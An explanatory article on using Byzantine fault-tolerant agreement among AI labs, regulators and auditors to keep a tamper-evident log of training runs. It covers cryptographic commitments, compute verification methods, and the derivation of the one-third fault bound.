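# Byzantine fault-tolerant agreement for AI training-run logs: fault limits, message cost and the number of parties

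## Who would keep the log and what it is for

Byzantine fault-tolerant agreement is a distributed computing technique that lets a group of computers keep identical copies of a log even when some of them crash or send false messages, alone or in coordination. One possible use is a shared record of AI training runs. AI labs, the governments that regulate them and outside auditors would each hold a copy and vote on what goes in, because none of them would accept a record that one of the others controls.

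A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Thousands of specialised chips process data for weeks or months and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The lab saves snapshots of the weights so that it can resume after a crash. These snapshots, along with the datasets, code and records of chip time, sit on machines that the lab owns or rents, and outsiders see what the lab chooses to show them.

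### Why anyone would want a record

Demand for training-run logs comes mostly from people who want rules about training and see no way to enforce them on trust. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed an international agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of training. Verification is a key part of the proposal because the parties do not trust one another.

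Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes a less demanding scheme. Companies would regularly report how they divide their computing power among categories such as AI research and serving customers, and third-party auditors would check the reports. He argues that developers could evade almost any limit on AI development by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Even a rule that only requires safeguards on large runs needs an account of all the chips, because a lab could otherwise do the same work elsewhere without the safeguards.

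A record would also help with ordinary product audits. The Future of Life Institute's *Verifiable Training of AI Models* describes a provider that has an auditor certify one model and then puts another into production without users being able to tell. With a fixed record of the weights the auditor examined, an inspector could at least compare them with the weights in production. Some of the push comes from inside the labs. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

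### Seven imagined members

To make the bounds and costs easier to follow, this section uses an imaginary consortium of seven members. Three are competing labs, A, B and C. Two are regulators: R1 has authority over A and B, and R2 has authority over C. The other two, U1 and U2, are auditors. A and B could be American and C Chinese, but this doesn't affect the arithmetic. Each member keeps a full copy of the log on its own machines and votes on every entry. An entry is one signed record that somebody submits to the log. The consortium can tolerate two faulty members, because fewer than a third of the members must be faulty.

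A log entry could follow the database that Dean and Larsen (2026) sketch in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. In it, a company accounts for every GPU-hour (one chip running for one hour) and lists the job's owner, the chip type, the time window, and the code and datasets. One sample row shows a research job of 96,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to 4,000 chips running for a day. In the seven-member consortium, lab A might report the same job hour by hour, at 4,000 GPU-hours per entry.

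### What a lab can prove with a log of its own

Suppose first that A keeps the log alone. Cryptography already gives it four useful tools.

A hash is a short string that a computer calculates from a file of any size. With the common function SHA-256, it is 256 bits long. Nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash, so if A alters a single weight in a snapshot of several terabytes, the hash no longer matches. A can also use a hash as a commitment by publishing it now, keeping the snapshot secret, and letting an inspector check the snapshot against it later. If the committed value is easy to guess, such as a figure for GPU-hours, A has to mix in a random number before hashing. Otherwise, a rival could hash every likely figure until one matched.

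A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and anyone with the matching public key can check. Once A has signed "run 12, hour 300: 4,000 GPU-hours", it cannot deny reporting that figure unless it claims that someone stole its key.

A hash chain links entries in order. Each new hash covers the new entry and the previous hash, $h_i = H(e_i, h_{i-1})$, where $e_i$ is the entry and $H$ the hash function. If A edits the entry for hour 300, the stored hashes from hour 300 onward no longer match the recomputed ones.

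A batch root is a single hash that commits to many entries. The computer hashes each entry, then combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, repeating this until one hash is left. With 1,024 hourly entries under one root, A can later prove that the entry for hour 300 was among them by showing that entry and ten other hashes, since $2^{10} = 1{,}024$.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) puts most of these parts into a ledger for a single training pipeline. It takes a root over the identifiers of all the training documents and a commitment to the initial weights. Then, at each step or checkpoint, it adds an entry with the documents used, the test results and a commitment to the new weights. According to the paper, its checks establish the integrity of the evidence but do not show that the training ran correctly.

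A more basic gap is that hashes expose a rewritten log only if someone other than A holds an old hash to compare. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026), which specifies a ledger for public participation in AI projects, relies on hashes in an append-only log to make rewriting or deletion detectable. But if A has the only copy, it can edit hour 300, recompute every later hash, sign everything again and present a valid chain. A can also equivocate, which means sending different versions of the same statement to different members. This requires no rewriting, because A can keep two chains from the start and tell R1 that hour 300 took 4,000 GPU-hours while telling U1 that it took 9,000. Both versions carry valid signatures, so R1 and U1 find out only if they compare what they received.

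### Why one keeper will not do among rivals

Better reporting rules help, but they don't remove every risk. Dean and Larsen want labs to publish their compute figures through a channel that punishes misreporting, but they list deception by executives and conspiracies unknown to the leadership among the remaining risks.

This arrangement can leave outsiders uncertain even when the lab is honest. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had unusually deep access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the ground that it could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so Anthropic was withholding evidence openly rather than tampering with it. But a rival lab or a foreign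 government reading the assessment still has to trust evidence it cannot see. A shared log could hold commitments to the redacted files, which would at least prevent anyone from swapping them afterwards, though it would not force Anthropic to publish them.

If a regulator keeps the log, the other parties still have to trust the keeper. R1 can punish A and B for tampering, but lab C and regulator R2 have no reason to believe R1 when it says that C's entry arrived late or that A's was there all along.

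The log could also be kept by a sealed machine that belongs to nobody in particular. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a ledger service of roughly this kind. It keeps its keys and latest state inside a trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor that the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The service can detect altered, missing or rolled-back records, provided that the operator cannot clone or roll back the contents of that environment. If the service crashes, it may lose both the keys and the state, and its replacement starts with new keys that do not match the published one. That may be tolerable for a commercial service, but for a record between hostile governments it is a single point of failure that someone could trigger deliberately. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, also thinks it might be foolhardy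 to rely on current hardware of this type to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China.

The remaining option is for several members to keep copies of the log and agree on its contents, even if some of them misbehave. A less demanding variant leaves the log with the lab and has outside witnesses sign its latest state.

A Byzantine fault is any departure from the protocol, including lying, silence and collusion. The name comes from a puzzle about generals, some of them traitors, who must agree on an attack by messenger. Auditor U1 commits such a fault if it votes for two different versions of hour 300. U1 also counts as faulty if its server is down, and the other members often cannot tell sabotage from a power cut.

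The log must have two properties, safety and liveness. Safety means that no two honest members ever accept conflicting entries at the same position. For example, if R1 and R2 are honest and R1's copy shows 4,000 GPU-hours at position 5,210, R2's copy never shows 9,000 there. Liveness means that the log eventually accepts valid entries, so lab C's report of a new run gets in even if lab A stalls. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. For instance, a log that never accepts anything is safe but not live.

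### Who could take the seats in late 2026

The lab seats look easiest to fill, at least on the American side. In September 2026 the heads of leading AI companies agreed with President Trump on voluntary safety standards that include independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

Candidates for the auditors' seats already work inside two labs. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR, alongside work with SecureBio and Accenture. It also names compute and training information, which a training log would contain, as commercially sensitive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, of 16 November 2026, lists Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its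 part as six people working for four months under scoped access rules, with the right to explain publicly what limits they worked under. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said he would grant.

METR appears on both lists, which makes it an obvious candidate for U1 but also means that one lapse at METR could affect two rival labs. A seat in the consortium would differ from evaluating models at a lab's invitation, because the auditor would need a copy of the log on its own machines and a vote that the lab could not take away.

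The regulators' roles are harder to fill. The European Union's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, which comes close to the role of R1 or R2. In China, the Cyberspace Administration already registers public AI services. National AI institutes have the technical staff, but they mostly test models and do not regulate. Britain's AI Security Institute has some relevant experience. Harack describes a demonstration in which the institute, Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined showed how parties could inspect a piece of code together and then run it on private data from several organisations without exposing the data. IFP recommends that countries with such institutes work together to build technical capacity for AI verification.

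### Where the talks and the verification proposals stand

Whether an R1 and an R2 would join the same consortium depends on diplomacy, which is at an early stage. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts AI safety talks among the key results of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, but warns that competition over chips and military uses leaves them vulnerable to worries about access and verification. In September the US and Chinese governments set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was to meet by November. The governments also agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House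 fact sheet does not define what counts as an incident.

Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported the same split in November. This counts heavily against a single international registry. A consortium without a central keeper fits the American position better, but an official who dislikes global governance may also object to seven parties having equal votes.

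Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the November meeting in Shenzhen produced an understanding that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. None of these accounts mentions a duty to disclose training runs.

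Research on verification is further along than the politics. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack and colleagues at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, concluded that many agreements appear checkable without speculative technology. It estimated that verifying rules on AI in data centres would take a few years to develop if governments make a serious effort. One scheme it describes needs verification hardware in the data centres and a neutral data centre that both sides have vetted. The hardware produces commitments to the lab's computations as they happen. The lab later brings its data to the neutral site, where checking the data against the commitments shows whether it is the original.

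Shih, Song and colleagues are more cautious in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026). They discuss three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, and say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical, mutually acceptable arrangements will need more research and testing.

The Oxford scheme assumes that both sides agree on which commitments the lab made, and when. A shared log would supply that agreement, which the neutral site needs in order to test data against a commitment. If the lab could replace a commitment after the fact, the site would check the wrong data.

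### A question from two literatures

We have not found a published design in which labs, regulators and auditors run Byzantine agreement over frontier training logs, though one may exist. We therefore have to combine research on agreement among unreliable computers with research on verifying AI.

Two 2022 papers describe related systems for federated learning, in which participants train one model together without pooling their data. *A Framework for Verifiable and Auditable Federated Anomaly Detection* uses a blockchain shared by a consortium of organisations to record which algorithm they are training, who takes part and how far training has progressed. *APPFLChain* relies on similar software, which can run with either a toolkit that tolerates Byzantine faults or a simpler one that tolerates only crashes and so assumes that a failed member stops and never lies. Participants in federated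 learning share an interest in the result, whereas Labs A, B and C train separate models and would each gain if the others fell behind.

The treaty proposals in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) are closer in spirit. In some of them, a large training run cannot begin until all the required parties have approved it cryptographically, so any one party can block a run by refusing or by not responding. But a log has to keep accepting entries while a member is silent or lying.

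## What goes into the log and what agreement cannot check

The seven members would vote mostly on hashes and counts, because the underlying files are too large to copy and too valuable to show a rival. Proposals for verifying AI training include five kinds of entry: a declaration of the run, a count of chip-hours or arithmetic operations, hashes of weight snapshots, hashes of the data order and code, and hashes of captured network traffic. A lab could start signing the first four now, but convincing the other members that they are accurate is harder, because the lab also produces the evidence.

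### Five candidate entries

Before starting a run, Lab A would sign a declaration stating the run's planned size, its purpose and any limits A promises to respect. Regulators already depend on rough versions of such declarations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Developers report this figure themselves, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no independent technical check on such figures in the EU, the United States or Britain.

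A declaration can also pin the run down in detail. In June 2026 Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed that the lab publish one hash before training:

$$h = H\big(H(\text{spec}) \,\|\, R(w_0) \,\|\, R(\text{data}) \,\|\, H(\text{claims})\big)$$

$H$ is the hash function, $R$ is the root of a hash tree and $\|$ joins strings. The specification describes the model's architecture and training procedure, $w_0$ is the initial weights, and the claims are promises such as a maximum number of operations.

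The compute count could come from the chip-hours that cloud companies already record for billing, but those records don't cover a lab that owns its machines. Electricity meters give a rough cross-check, but they cannot distinguish training from a climate simulation, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published false-alarm rates for detecting training this way. The most direct method is to count operations on the chip. Nvidia's H100 has counters that do this, but Nvidia built them for debugging and firmware can access them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would take 18 months to four years to develop a tamper-resistant meter, which would then take another four years to spread widely.

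A trusted execution environment, a walled-off part of a processor, could sign the count or attest to which code ran. The same survey reported in April 2026 that GPU versions did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, while a frontier training run uses thousands. Intel's older version, SGX, has also been successfully attacked many times.

Weight snapshots are easy to hash, and labs save them anyway. The hash shows that A had a certain file by a certain time, but not how A got it. The file might contain random numbers or another lab's model.

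To record the data order and code, A would hash each batch of training data in sequence, along with the software, settings and random seed. A can do this in advance if the dataset is fixed. In reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its training data as it goes, so A could only commit to that data batch by batch.

Hashes of network traffic would come from a device on the cables of A's data centre. They are the only candidate that doesn't start with the lab's own account of what it did, but they are also the least mature, since nobody has yet tested the full device.

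### Snapshots and transcripts

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, worked out how snapshots might become evidence. The chip's firmware, its built-in control software, interrupts the chip's work at random moments and copies whatever part of the model's weights is in the chip's memory to the lab's storage. It hashes the copy, then either keeps the hash on the chip or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The moments have to be random, or the lab could swap in innocent weights just before each snapshot.

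The lab keeps a training transcript containing the settings and random seed, the data in order of use, and full checkpoints of the weights saved during training. The inspectors get only hashes of this transcript. They choose chips at random and inspect them on site or at a neutral location, where they check the serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. The lab must then match each stored hash to a transcript that leads to the hashed weights.

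Repeating a whole training run to test a transcript would cost as much as the original. Shavit therefore borrows from proof-of-learning, a method that Jia and colleagues published in 2021 for showing who trained a model. The inspector picks two neighbouring checkpoints, $W_i$ and $W_{i+k}$, which are $k$ training steps apart. Starting from $W_i$ and using the data listed for those steps, the inspector trains again and gets $W'_{i+k}$. The segment passes if

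$$\lVert W_{i+k} - W'_{i+k} \rVert_2 < \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ allows for small rounding differences between runs. This all happens on a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection, so the inspectors never see the raw data.

Detecting a large run takes a manageable number of inspections. Suppose an owner has 100,000 H100s and secretly uses some of them for a run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP. Finishing it in 30 days takes at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, a chip that worked on the run all month holds at least one with probability $1 - e^{-3} \approx 0.95$. Inspecting one random chip finds a snapshot from the run with probability of about $0.038 \times 0.95 \approx 0.036$, so a little over 60 inspections a month give a 0.9 probability of finding at least one. Shavit puts the figure at 771 inspections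 a year, and at 24,300 for a run the size of GPT-3, which is about thirty times smaller.

The transcript test is weaker. Researchers found ways to forge transcripts that passed the original proof-of-learning check. Shavit's version also has to withstand a lab that knows the true transcript and might spend more on a fake than it spent on the run. In 2026 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* still classed proof of training as needing research and development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists detecting code and data designed to fool partial re-runs as an open problem.

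There has been more progress on the rounding differences. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report bit-for-bit repeats of training for a model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100s, which slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2%. Exact repeats matter for a log made of hashes because the smallest rounding difference changes a hash completely. If training repeats exactly, an inspector can hash the recomputed checkpoint and compare that hash with the log. Otherwise A also has to keep the original checkpoint until the inspection, so that the inspector can measure its distance from the recomputed one.

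### Network taps and later challenges

A newer approach moves the measuring device off the chips and onto the cables. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, describe the device, and Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes the inspection around it. Both are written for two rival parties. If regulator R2, which has no authority over lab A, wanted to check A's data centre, it would go roughly like this:

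1. The tap copies the traffic that crosses the boundary of A's cluster, groups the packets and hashes each group. It does not interpret the contents.
2. Signed hashes, and nothing else, go to R2 over an optical fibre. A passive splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, gives A the same signal. A recomputes the hashes to confirm that the tap isn't leaking anything.
3. A and R2 each note when the hashes arrive. The tap sends no timestamps, because their last digits could carry hidden information.
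4. A stores the original traffic, or keeps the means to reproduce it, and writes a manifest that matches hashes to jobs.
5. At any later time, R2 picks a random sample of hashes. A brings the data behind them into an isolated audit environment inside its own facility. There, each side's computers check the data against the hashes, re-run the computation and compare verdicts.
6. If the verdicts agree, a minimal result goes to both parties. When there is no problem it may list only the hashes that R2 challenged.

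A challenge can fail in three ways. If A cannot produce data that matches the hash, A has failed outright. If the data matches but the re-run gives a different output, A may have lied about the job, or there may have been a technical fault. If the two sides' computers give different results, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins. Cankaya leaves the rules for that investigation to later negotiation, although a treaty could easily break down over them.

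Random sampling keeps the number of checks small. If A misreports 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges catch at least one false record with probability $1 - 0.999^{3200} \approx 0.96$, however much traffic there is. But they would almost certainly miss a single false record among a billion, because sampling only limits the share of records that can be false without being detected.

Cankaya and colleagues designed the device for traffic between an AI service and its customers, and their software simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, against 100 gigabits for a typical link. They also found that a dishonest operator could hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token (a word or part of a word) of a language model's output, because checks that re-run the model tolerate small deviations. A cluster of 200,000 GPUs at full capacity could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough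 to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. Making the output exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a similar scheme that limits how much information the outputs could hide. The limit is tighter when a permitted computation predicts each output better.

Logging a training run also requires taps inside the cluster, because the chips exchange most of their intermediate results there. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put taps between servers. They have not yet worked out how to match the captured packets to particular steps of the training calculation, and their taps cannot capture traffic between chips in the same server.

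If only R2 stored the tap's hashes, R2 could rely on them, but Lab C and auditor U1 would have to trust R2's record of which hashes arrived and when. In the consortium, the hashes would go into the shared log, so all seven members would hold the same list before anyone chose a sample.

### Proofs instead of re-runs

Re-running a job requires a place where A is willing to bring its data. A zero-knowledge proof would remove that need by letting A convince anyone that a specified computation on committed data gave a particular result, without revealing the data.

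*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) shows what such a proof could establish about fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. A lab could not swap in forbidden data, skip or reorder updates, or change the settings without failing the check, and outsiders would learn only some hashes, the budgets and whether the run met the policy. However, these proofs are slow to produce. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving one step of a lightweight kind of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-centre GPU for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Checking a proof takes seconds at most.

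*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) raises a second difficulty. Proofs of training generally expose the training procedure, which is often a trade secret, because the public program that checks the proofs contains that procedure.

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues tries to solve both problems. Its public checking program reads a private specification, so outsiders see only the specification's hash. To save computation, the lab proves only randomly chosen parts of the calculation. If at least 1% of a matrix's entries are wrong, testing 4,605 random entries misses the error with a probability of at most about $10^{-20}$. Each proof also updates a running total of operations, and the lab cannot produce a valid proof once the total passes its declared limit. The combined proof is about 200 kilobytes.

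None of this exists at scale. The designers expect a deployable proof of concept in about three years, around mid-2029, and list thirteen open problems. The design also leaves out mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token, and reinforcement learning. The designers acknowledge that both are increasingly important at the frontier, so even a successful prototype would cover only part of what a lab like A does.

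### How much data one run produces

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s with about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. At the chips' rated speed of $10^{15}$ operations per second, this would take 27 days. Large runs get well under the rated speed. At an assumed 40% of it, the run would take 67 days, rounded up here to 70 days, or 1,680 hours. The table estimates what a run of this size would produce if A collected every kind of evidence. The estimates are based on assumed values of 200 bytes for a signed meter reading, five seconds for a training step and one traffic hash every 10 milliseconds.

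| Evidence | Records per hour | Size of each record | Data behind the records |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Meter reading from each chip | 16,384 | 200 bytes | none |
| Random snapshots at Shavit's rate | about 68 | 32 bytes | parts of the weights |
| Full checkpoint | 1 | 32 bytes | 810 GB |
| Data and code for each training step | 720 | 32 bytes | the training batches |
| Traffic on one 100-gigabit link | 360,000 | 32 bytes | up to 45 TB |

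This comes to about 377,000 records and 15 megabytes an hour. The volume is modest, but the members would have to agree on more than 100 records a second for a single run.

A can avoid this problem by building a hash tree over each hour's records and submitting only the root. Each entry also needs a run number, a start and end time, a record count, the previous entry's hash, a commitment to the hour's total GPU-hours and one or two signatures, which brings it to about 250 bytes. The whole run adds 1,680 entries, or 420 kilobytes, to the log. If A later has to show that a particular meter reading was in a batch, it supplies the reading and 19 hashes (608 bytes). A run with ten times as many chips would need three or four more hashes per proof, but the log would stay the same size.

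Hourly batches leave A up to an hour to change its records before the root fixes them. With a root every minute, A has one minute, and the log grows to about 100,000 entries and 25 megabytes for the run. A needs far more storage than this for the underlying data, which it has to keep for later challenges. Hourly checkpoints alone would take 1.4 petabytes, unless A keeps fewer of them and can reproduce the rest exactly.

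### Four ways to cheat

The first cheat is backdating. At hour 320, A realises that the records for hour 300 look bad and wants to replace them. The members have already accepted the root for hour 300, and their copies show what came after it. A can submit a correction, but it will appear at hour 320. Agreement therefore prevents A from backdating records by more than the length of one batch. It does not prevent A from training a model in September and presenting it as new work in October. To rule that out, someone other than A has to supply something unpredictable at the start of training. In the zero-knowledge design, an auditor picks random data samples after the lab has published its opening hash, and the lab must train on exactly those samples in the first step.

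Agreement also stops A from equivocating, as in the earlier example where it gave R1 and U1 different figures for hour 300. An entry needs matching votes from five of the seven members, and two faulty members cannot collect five votes for each version, so at most one version enters the log. Anyone who holds both versions can use A's signatures on them as evidence against A.

If A trains a model on chips it never reports, the parties have nothing to vote on, and all seven copies of the log will be identical but missing that run. The log can help reveal gaps in a declared run, because A has promised an entry for every hour. But a missing entry may have an innocent cause, such as an interruption in training. Meta's run had 419 interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day.

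Baker and colleagues divide the search for undeclared work into accounting for all the chips in known data centres and looking for hidden ones. The first task is partly arithmetic. If inspectors know that A has 100,000 chips, A must account for 2.4 million GPU-hours each day, including idle time. The consortium would need a list of chips and their owners to do this, and a way to catch two members counting the same chips. Finding hidden chips is harder. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Its effort to locate large data centres found the sites of only 15% of the chips. Satellites reliably spot facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. The difficulty of finding hidden chips is probably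 the most serious gap in the scheme, and better agreement among the members would not close it.

The last cheat is to sign a false measurement. A's meters show 9,000 GPU-hours and A reports 4,000. The signature is valid, the format is correct and A sends everyone the same figure, so the honest members accept it. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov noted in 1999 that their own protocol, Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance (PBFT), does not stop a faulty client from writing garbage data to a file in a shared file system. Every honest replica then stores the same garbage. Access controls limit the damage by preventing A from filing entries in C's name, but A can still file false entries about itself.

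Having a device sign instead of the lab helps only if A cannot tamper with the device. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want an outside record of network traffic because they warn that, without one, a lab could invent a consistent set of hashes for a computation that never took place. Someone also has to visit the data centre, open some of the machines, compare power use with the reported hours and re-run a sample of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection and coarse power monitoring as ready for use, though inspections take a lot of labour and cannot be continuous.

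The log makes these checks more effective because it fixes A's records before they are checked. Shavit points out that the lab has to commit to a transcript without knowing how inspectors will test it, and that inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as nuclear inspectors do. If A learned before the roots were final which hours U1 would sample, it could prepare honest records for those hours and invent the rest. The members should therefore accept the roots before drawing the sample.

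### Keeping the contents secret

PBFT does not keep data secret. Castro and Liskov explain that each copy of the service needs unencrypted data to carry out operations on it efficiently, so one faulty member can leak everything. In the consortium, lab C would hold one of those copies, so if lab A put its actual training settings or data into the log, C would have them within seconds.

Members don't need to read an entry to vote on it. They check the signature, the format, the batch number and the link to the previous entry, and commitments are enough for that. A can later open a single record to R1 by showing it together with its 19 hashes, while C learns nothing about it. A has to mix a random number into each dataset hash, as with GPU-hour figures, because C could otherwise hash every public dataset and look for a match.

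If A sends roots only while it is training, C can still see from the pattern of entries when a run starts, stops or crashes. A could prevent this by sending a root of the same size every minute, whether or not a run is under way. A would need to protect its declarations similarly, by committing to the details and opening them only to the regulator in charge. The zero-knowledge design makes the running total of operations public, which would let C follow A's progress step by step. It would be better for A to show the total only to R1 and give the other members a proof that it is below the limit.

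## Why fewer than a third of the members may be faulty

The consortium's five-vote requirement and its limit of two faulty members both follow from the rule that $n$ must be greater than $3f$, where $n$ is the number of members and $f$ is the most that may be faulty. Researchers first proved this rule for members without digital signatures, using an argument about three parties. Counting votes gives the same limit for members who can sign messages but don't know how long a message may take to arrive.

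### Three parties and one liar

Suppose the only members are lab A, regulator R1 and auditor U1, and one of them may be lying. A tells the other two how many GPU-hours it used in hour 300. R1 and U1 then tell each other what they heard. Everyone knows who sent each message, but nobody signs anything. The honest members must all record the same figure, and if A is honest, it must be the figure A reported. Consider three cases:

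1. A is honest and reports 4,000 to both. U1 lies and tells R1 that A reported 9,000. R1 must record 4,000, because A is honest.
2. A is honest and reports 9,000 to both. R1 lies and tells U1 that A reported 4,000. U1 must record 9,000.
3. A is the liar. It reports 4,000 to R1 and 9,000 to U1, and they pass on what they heard truthfully.

In case 3, R1 receives the same messages as in case 1, so it records 4,000. U1 receives the same messages as in case 2 and records 9,000, so two honest members hold conflicting copies.

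This argument goes back to *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980). Lamport, Shostak and Pease retold it with a commander and two lieutenants in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), where they warned readers to be suspicious of such informal reasoning because they had seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results. The 1980 paper contains the rigorous proof, which shows that no number of extra message rounds helps. Before that paper appeared, people generally assumed that three computers could tolerate a fault in one of them.

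A fourth member solves the problem. If R2 joins, A reports to three others, and each of them passes on what it heard. Every listener then has three reports of A's figure and records whichever value appears at least twice, or "no value" if none does. If A sends 4,000 to R1 and R2 but 9,000 to U1, all three listeners get the same three reports and record 4,000. If A is honest and U1 lies, R1 still has 4,000 from both A and R2.

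Larger groups face the same limit. Suppose a protocol let six members withstand two liars. Three parties could then each run the computers of two members. A single dishonest party would control two members, which the protocol can withstand, so the three parties could tolerate one liar. That is impossible, so the six-member protocol cannot exist. The same argument works whenever $n \le 3f$, because each party then runs at most $f$ members. It fails for seven members and two liars, because one party would have to run three members.

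Decentralized Thoughts (2019), a blog about distributed computing, describes the three-party case as two parties accusing each other without proof. Signatures provide that proof, so this argument alone does not establish the one-third limit for a log whose members sign everything.

### Counting votes

The second derivation holds whether or not members can sign. In *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (1999), Castro and Liskov start from a member's inability to tell a dead server from a slow one. If $f$ members may be silent permanently, anyone who waits for more than $n-f$ replies might wait forever. The quorum $q$, the number of matching votes needed to accept an entry, can therefore be at most $n-f$.

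The quorum also has to be large enough to prevent two conflicting entries from getting in. Two quorums cast $2q$ votes between them, and there are only $n$ members, so at least $2q-n$ members belong to both. An honest member never votes for two different entries at the same position. If at least one member of the overlap is honest, the two quorums cannot have accepted conflicting entries. But the overlap could contain all $f$ faulty members, so it must have at least $f+1$ members:

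$$2q-n \ge f+1 \quad\text{and}\quad q \le n-f \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge 3f+1.$$

When up to two members may be faulty, a group of seven can use a quorum of five. Any two quorums then share at least three members, so at least one shared member is honest. In a group of six, no member can safely wait for more than four votes. Two quorums of four may share only two members, and both may be faulty.

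If members could crash but never lie, an overlap of one member would be enough. Liskov (2010), in *From Viewstamped Replication to Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, shows that $2f+1$ members suffice in that case. Five members could then survive two crashes, and the consortium needs its other two members only because some members might lie.

For each group size, the table gives the largest $f$ and the smallest quorum that protects against that many faulty members, which is $(n+f+1)/2$, rounded up.

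| Members ($n$) | Faults tolerated ($f$) | Quorum ($q$) | Members shared by any two quorums |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 7 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 8 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 8 | 5 |
| 12 | 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 13 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

The number of faults a consortium can tolerate rises only at 4, 7, 10 and 13 members. A consortium of four that adds one or two members still tolerates only one fault, but has to send more messages. If U1 and U2 both left the seven-member consortium, the remaining five would tolerate one fault, the same number as four would.

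### What signatures change

How much signatures help depends on whether the members know the longest time a message can take. Suppose they do, and A wants to broadcast a figure to everyone. Lamport and colleagues give a method that works with any number of liars:

1. A signs its figure and sends it to every other member.
2. A member that receives a figure for the first time adds its own signature and forwards it to everyone who has not yet signed it.
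3. This goes on for $f+1$ rounds. In round $k$, members ignore any message with fewer than $k$ signatures.
4. A member that ends up with exactly one figure records it. If it has two or more, A must have signed conflicting figures, and the member records "no valid entry".

The liars might try to show R1 a second figure in the last round, when R1 has no time left to pass it on. But a message in that round needs $f+1$ signatures, so at least one must come from an honest member, who has already forwarded the figure to everyone. R1 and the other honest members therefore finish with the same set of figures.

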